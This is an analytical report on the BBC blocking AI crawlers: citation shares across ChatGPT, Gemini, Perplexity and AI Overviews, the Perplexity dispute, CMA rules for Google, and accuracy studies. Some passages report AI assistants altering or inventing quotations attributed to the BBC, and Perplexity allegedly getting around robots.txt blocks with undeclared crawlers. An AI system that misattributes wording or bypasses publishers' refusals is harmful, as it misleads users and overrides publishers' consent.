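The share of answers measures how often a user would come across the BBC, so an answer with three different BBC links counts once. The share of links measures how much of the news sourcing went to the BBC, so the same answer counts three times. These figures can differ widely. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of answers, but the Guardian supplied only 27% of ChatGPT's news links because those answers also cited other outlets. The BBC's 41% in AI Overviews is a share of news links, not of all sources. Across the four tools, news outlets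 made up only 40% of sources, followed by government websites at 23%.

IPPR described the experiment as small-scale. If the queries are treated as a random sample, the true figure for AI Overviews could be between about 40% and 65%. The zero results are more precise, but an assistant that cited the BBC in 3% of its answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of not citing it in any of 100 answers. IPPR also cautioned that the sources an AI tool cites "can change overnight".

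### Why ChatGPT and Gemini left the BBC out

OpenAI has in effect confirmed that the BBC's refusal explains its absence from ChatGPT. "We also respect the choice of publishers like BBC News," a spokesperson said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. IPPR's result may not last, because OpenAI dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt for ChatGPT-User in December 2025, after IPPR had finished testing. The BBC now depends more on OpenAI's goodwill.

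The best evidence that blocking works on Gemini is the comparison with AI Overviews, which Google also runs. When IPPR gave both the same queries, more than half of the AI Overviews used the BBC, but none of the Gemini answers did. Publishers could refuse Gemini, but not AI Overviews, without affecting their place in Google Search. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two products may choose sources differently, but blocking probably explains why Gemini never used Britain's most popular news site.

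Google-Extended covers both training and retrieval for Gemini, and a publisher must accept or refuse both. The BBC therefore can't let Gemini cite its latest news without also letting Google train on it. Google has defended this by arguing that publishers would otherwise "free-ride", appearing in Gemini's answers to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible.

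### The dispute with Perplexity

In June 2025 the BBC wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and accused the company of reproducing BBC content "verbatim". It told Perplexity to stop using BBC material, delete any it held and propose compensation for past use. The BBC alleged copyright infringement in the UK and a breach of its terms of use. BBC News reported that this was the corporation's first such action against an AI company.

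The BBC had disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers, and the letter also alleged that the company "is clearly not respecting robots.txt". Srinivas had denied similar accusations in an interview with Fast Company a year earlier. Perplexity responded to the letter by accusing the BBC of trying "to preserve Google's illegal monopoly", but did not explain how Google was involved. The company also says that it doesn't build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products run, and so doesn't use websites to pre-train them. This may be a fair answer to a complaint about training, but the BBC was objecting to what Perplexity's answers reproduced.

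Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services to websites, accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to get around blocks. Perplexity said it follows robots.txt but acknowledged working with third-party crawlers, and said it had changed its agreements so that these would follow the file too. Those crawlers could explain why BBC pages appeared in Perplexity's answers even if its own bots followed robots.txt. The BBC could hardly block crawlers it did not know about.

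IPPR's test came at least three months after the letter, and the BBC was still Perplexity's most-cited news source, so the BBC's refusal was not keeping its journalism out of Perplexity. The figures don't identify who fetched the pages or when, because a link looks the same whether the text came from Perplexity's crawler, a supplier's crawler or a search index. The BBC's server logs and Perplexity's contracts with its suppliers would be better evidence. At the end of January 2026, Tobitt still described the matter as a threat to sue and reported no lawsuit or settlement.

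Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI companies as training data. If the accusation is true, AI companies can buy a publisher's articles even if the publisher has blocked each of their crawlers by name.

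### Google Search and the competition regulator

Googlebot collected pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews, so the BBC could not block one use without blocking the other. The 52.5% figure is therefore not evidence that Google ignored the BBC's wishes.

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, a legal finding of entrenched market power that allows the CMA to set rules for a company's conduct. On 3 June 2026 it required Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features in search, and barred Google from penalising them in its rankings for doing so. The CMA's full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), also covers training, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular job). Google must attribute the content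 it uses clearly and accurately, and give users a way to reach it.

The CMA rejected some of the BBC's requests. The BBC and other respondents thought Google should run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block one and allow the other. The CMA judged that better controls would work about as well at lower cost, and that someone would have to monitor Google's use of the pages either way. The BBC also wanted separate choices over training, fine-tuning and retrieval. The CMA refused, partly because it feared that too many settings would make the controls harder to use.

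Google immediately announced a test of the new control. Maxwell (2026) explained in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* that site owners can use a setting in Search Console, Google's service for website managers, to leave AI Overviews and the chatbot-like AI Mode while staying eligible for ordinary results. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the setting worldwide. The CMA's rule, however, protects content only in answers shown to users in the UK. Most of the requirement was due to come into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages, so the BBC could, for example, keep its investigations out of AI Overviews but leave its recipes in.

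Some publishers told the CMA that they might not dare to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page. The CMA acknowledged the concern and said it would bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. In January, it had said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on payment and other terms.

The rule bars Google from getting around a publisher's refusal by, for instance, paying another company to crawl the site. But it lets Google use open-source datasets, which the CMA reasoned are "available to anyone to use", and Common Crawl's archive seems to be one. The Guardian, the Financial Times and others had asked the CMA to close this route, but it declined. Google could therefore respect the BBC's refusal in Search and still take older BBC pages from a public dataset.

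### Training leaves no citations

IPPR's figures measure retrieval, so they can't establish whether any of these companies trained on BBC journalism. A model trained on thousands of BBC articles may never link to one. OpenAI could therefore have used BBC pages heavily in training before October 2023, despite ChatGPT's figure of zero. Perplexity's 36% is also consistent with its claim that it doesn't pre-train models, though its answers presumably still depend on models that other companies trained, perhaps partly on BBC pages.

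In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 large language models dating from 2019 to 2023. By Common Crawl's account of the study, at least 64% were trained on filtered copies of its archive. BBC pages were in the archive, so some of those models were very probably trained on them. But each developer filters the data differently, so a page's presence in the archive does not prove that a particular model was trained on it.

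Questioning a model about the news would not settle the matter either, because newspapers and agencies report many of the same events as the BBC. Skrenta made a similar remark to Reisner to play down the importance of any one publication: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." A long passage of BBC prose reproduced word for word would be stronger evidence, though the model might have learned it from a site that had copied the BBC. A reliable answer would have to come from the developers' training records.

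The BBC also cannot expect companies to undo past training. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content already added to the models behind its AI search features, and the CMA did not require it to. Old BBC pages can also enter new models. A developer that starts training in 2027 can still download the crawls that Common Crawl made before October 2023, which include BBC reporting.

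## Whether blocking serves the public and the publisher

The block has kept BBC journalism out of ChatGPT's answers. When the think tank IPPR published its test of four AI tools, it wrote that OpenAI's respect for the BBC's wishes "comes at a cost to the public", because Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet is missing from the country's most widely used AI tool.

ChatGPT still answers questions about the news, but it draws on outlets other than the BBC, most often the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent. These are reputable, but users lose a source with a duty of impartiality, which newspapers do not have. The mix of sources also depends partly on which publishers have signed a contract or blocked a crawler, and IPPR warned that this could amplify particular viewpoints "without users' knowledge". IPPR's headline, that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire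 than on the BBC, is accurate but makes the problem sound worse than it is, since GB News appeared in only 3% of answers.

The downside of blocking also depends on how many people rely on AI for news. One in five Britons now use it to get news, according to a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*), but the BBC still dominates. Many ChatGPT users presumably see or hear BBC news elsewhere. The number who don't will probably grow. In the Reuters Institute's international surveys, the share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

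IPPR wants the government to make AI companies pay fairly for news and to help set up collective licences that include a wide range of publishers. It also proposes standard "nutrition labels" showing where an AI answer came from, and public funding for a BBC-led AI news service. It does not ask the BBC to lift its block.

IPPR's position is mostly close to the BBC's, since both want AI companies to pay for journalism and to show where they got it. But IPPR counts the BBC's absence as a loss to the public now, while the BBC evidently thinks the loss is worth bearing until it gets acceptable terms, which could take years. Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google executive, said in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* that he would like every AI company to deal with every publisher "at least at a base layer", but that both sides would need structures and incentives to do so.

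The BBC could fill the gap sooner by signing its own contract with OpenAI. But that would not help local and smaller publishers. IPPR fears the current arrangements could sideline them, according to Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says*.

### How accurately AI assistants report the news

One reply to IPPR is that people lose little if ChatGPT would have garbled the BBC's reporting anyway. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant issues of some kind, as Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reported. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations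 attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in them.

Some errors were factual, such as a Gemini answer claiming that the NHS advises smokers against using vapes to quit. Others misattributed wording to the BBC. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) described a Perplexity answer on the Middle East that cited the BBC and described Iran as having shown "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive", although the BBC's reporting had used neither word.

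The BBC then led a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same assistants, again asking them to use the broadcaster's own material. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to these questions and found a significant issue in 45%. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) also compares the BBC's own results from the two rounds:

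| Share of answers with a significant issue | BBC, December 2024 | BBC, May–June 2025 | All broadcasters, May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Number of answers | 362 | 237 | 2,709 |

The overall improvement at the BBC is too large to be chance if each answer counts as an independent test, but the fall in accuracy problems could easily be luck in samples of this size. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison is rough.

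The 45% figure includes answers whose main fault was a missing or useless link, although the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents it as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. Gemini raised the average considerably because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. A more relevant figure for the BBC is 15%, the share of answers referring to a participating broadcaster's content that had significant inaccuracies.

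Broadcasters ran both studies and have an interest in the result. Their journalists graded products that compete for their audience, and the EBU used the findings to argue that publishers need more control over their content. The journalists may have graded strictly, but anyone can check many of their examples against the original articles.

A more serious problem is that neither study addresses IPPR's argument, because both tested assistants that had been told to use a broadcaster's journalism and didn't compare them with assistants that couldn't reach it. A fair test would put the same questions to the same assistant with and without access to the BBC, and have reviewers grade the answers without knowing which were which. When ChatGPT can't use the BBC, it uses the Guardian or Reuters instead, and there is no obvious reason it would summarise them more faithfully. The errors are a good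 reason to be wary of AI answers, but they don't show that people are better informed when those answers leave out the BBC.

They do show why the BBC might want to stay out. In BBC research that the EBU cited, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. One ChatGPT answer was about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent 38 years in prison. It cited the BBC for the claim that Merseyside Police reopened their investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article made clear that they reopened it during his appeal. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called this unfair to the police and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint. If ChatGPT were blocked from BBC content, it might still make the same mistake, but it would be less likely to attribute it to the BBC.

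### Results from 2026

The free version of ChatGPT in the EBU study ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced both, so the study's 45% figure describes the products as they were in mid-2025. The EBU was still citing the figure in July 2026, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

More recent tests are more favourable to chatbots, at least on false claims. The American public broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting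 foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught this falsehood. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results fared worse.

The BBC and the EBU tested whether chatbots summarise articles faithfully, which is a different skill from spotting a false premise. A chatbot could reject all Russian propaganda and still misquote a trade union leader. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, described three audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but failed on context and judgement, sometimes lending legitimacy to conspiracy theories. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, attributes chatbot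 errors to a "confidence problem". This is consistent with the EBU study, in which the assistants refused only 0.5% of questions.

Few users will catch the mistakes themselves. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This also weakens the case for letting ChatGPT access the BBC's site, because fewer people would visit the site than would read an answer citing it.

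### What blocking does to a publisher's traffic

Large news sites received about 7% fewer weekly visits in the six weeks after they blocked crawlers, according to the April 2026 revision of Zhao and Berman's *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025). Publishers had blocked crawlers partly because they believed this would protect their traffic.

Zhao and Berman used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in traffic at sites that had just blocked crawlers with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet done so or never did. Traffic to a news site rises and falls for many reasons, so comparing only the weeks before and after a block would prove little. If visits to a newspaper fell by 10% after it blocked crawlers, while visits to the comparison sites fell by 3%, the newspaper would have kept 90% of its traffic and the others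 97%. Dividing 0.90 by 0.97 gives about 0.93, so the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of about 7%.

That conclusion is right only if the newspaper's traffic would otherwise have moved like the comparison sites' traffic. Zhao and Berman checked whether publishers had changed other robots.txt instructions at the same time and found no changes that affected search engines, which rules out one alternative explanation. But the sample has only 30 sites, and about 80% of them blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, leaving roughly six that never did.

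The estimates have also changed a great deal between versions:

| | December 2025 version | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Sites that blocked later | Sites that blocked later or never |
| Fall in total visits | 23%, measured monthly | About 7%, measured weekly over six weeks |
| Fall in visits by people | 14% | Not statistically significant |

Total visits may include bots, so Zhao and Berman also used a research company's browsing records from a panel of American households. The December version of the paper reported a clear fall in human visits. In the revision, the estimate was still negative but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate for total visits also stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks, either because the effect faded or because the data became too noisy to detect it.

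The December version also found that human visits to medium-sized news sites rose by about 60% after the sites blocked crawlers. A change to robots.txt seems unlikely to have caused that increase, so the result suggests that the household panel is unreliable for sites with few recorded visits.

It is also unclear why blocking would reduce visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that a blocked publisher appears less often in AI answers, so fewer people are reminded of it. But many of these sites blocked the crawlers in the second half of 2023, when ChatGPT had only just regained live access to the web and can't have been sending them many readers. A block on training would take even longer to affect visits, because the developer would first have to build a new model. The 7% drop therefore suggests that blocking did not bring readers back, but it is only weak evidence that blocking drove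 them away.

The sample includes the BBC's international site, bbc.com, which had 5.8 billion visits in 2023. Most of the others are commercial and lose revenue more directly when visits fall. A British household pays the same licence fee whether or not it opens the BBC News website, so a 7% fall in UK visits would not immediately cost the BBC anything. It would matter later, because the BBC has to persuade the public and Parliament that enough people use it to justify the fee. The commercial argument applies better to bbc.com, which carries advertising for readers abroad.

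The household panel is American, so even a precise result from it would be weak evidence about licence fee payers. The traffic figures also leave out people who read a publisher's work inside an AI product. Most of these people are lost customers for a newspaper, but the BBC could reasonably count them as people it has served, provided the AI's answer is accurate and names the BBC. On that view, the block could reduce the BBC's audience even if visits to its site did not change.

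Zhao and Berman accept that some publishers may knowingly give up traffic now to negotiate better licences later, but their data can't show whether this works.

### Misinformation sites rarely block

Richard Fletcher's warning that blocking could lower the quality of AI answers about news is more serious if unreliable sites stay open to crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) examined the robots.txt files of thousands of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, an American ratings organisation, had classed as reputable news or misinformation. Among sites with a valid file, 60% of the reputable ones fully refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had widened since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

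However, sites can also block crawlers without robots.txt, by configuring their servers to reject requests made under a crawler's name. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of both reputable and misinformation sites blocked the requests. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, although reputable sites were still more likely to block another Anthropic crawler name (18%, compared with 10% of misinformation sites).

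Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar pattern among 3,668 news outlets, using the same organisation's ratings. Of the outlets with high factual standards, 55% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. Politically neutral outlets blocked it most often, at 58%, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning outlets.

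They also looked for an effect in FineWeb, a training dataset filtered from Common Crawl's archive. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from strongly partisan websites rose from 27.7% to 31%. Their discussion section gives much larger increases for partisan sites, which are hard to reconcile with these results.

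Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not claim that blocking caused the shift. The comparison starts three years before OpenAI released GPTBot, and in September 2022 only about 3% of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, with little difference between balanced and partisan ones. Some of the change could therefore have happened before blocking became common. The share of text that scored well for educational quality rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, although they had suspected that restrictions might lower that quality.

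Neither paper tested a model's answers, and a developer can make up for missing journalism by licensing articles, giving reliable sources more weight in training, or using copies from before the blocks. The chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard tested in August 2026 rejected most foreign propaganda, after three years of reputable publishers increasingly blocking crawlers. They might have done better still with full access to those publishers. But if blocking had left models easily misled by misinformation sites, that test is one place where the effect should have appeared.
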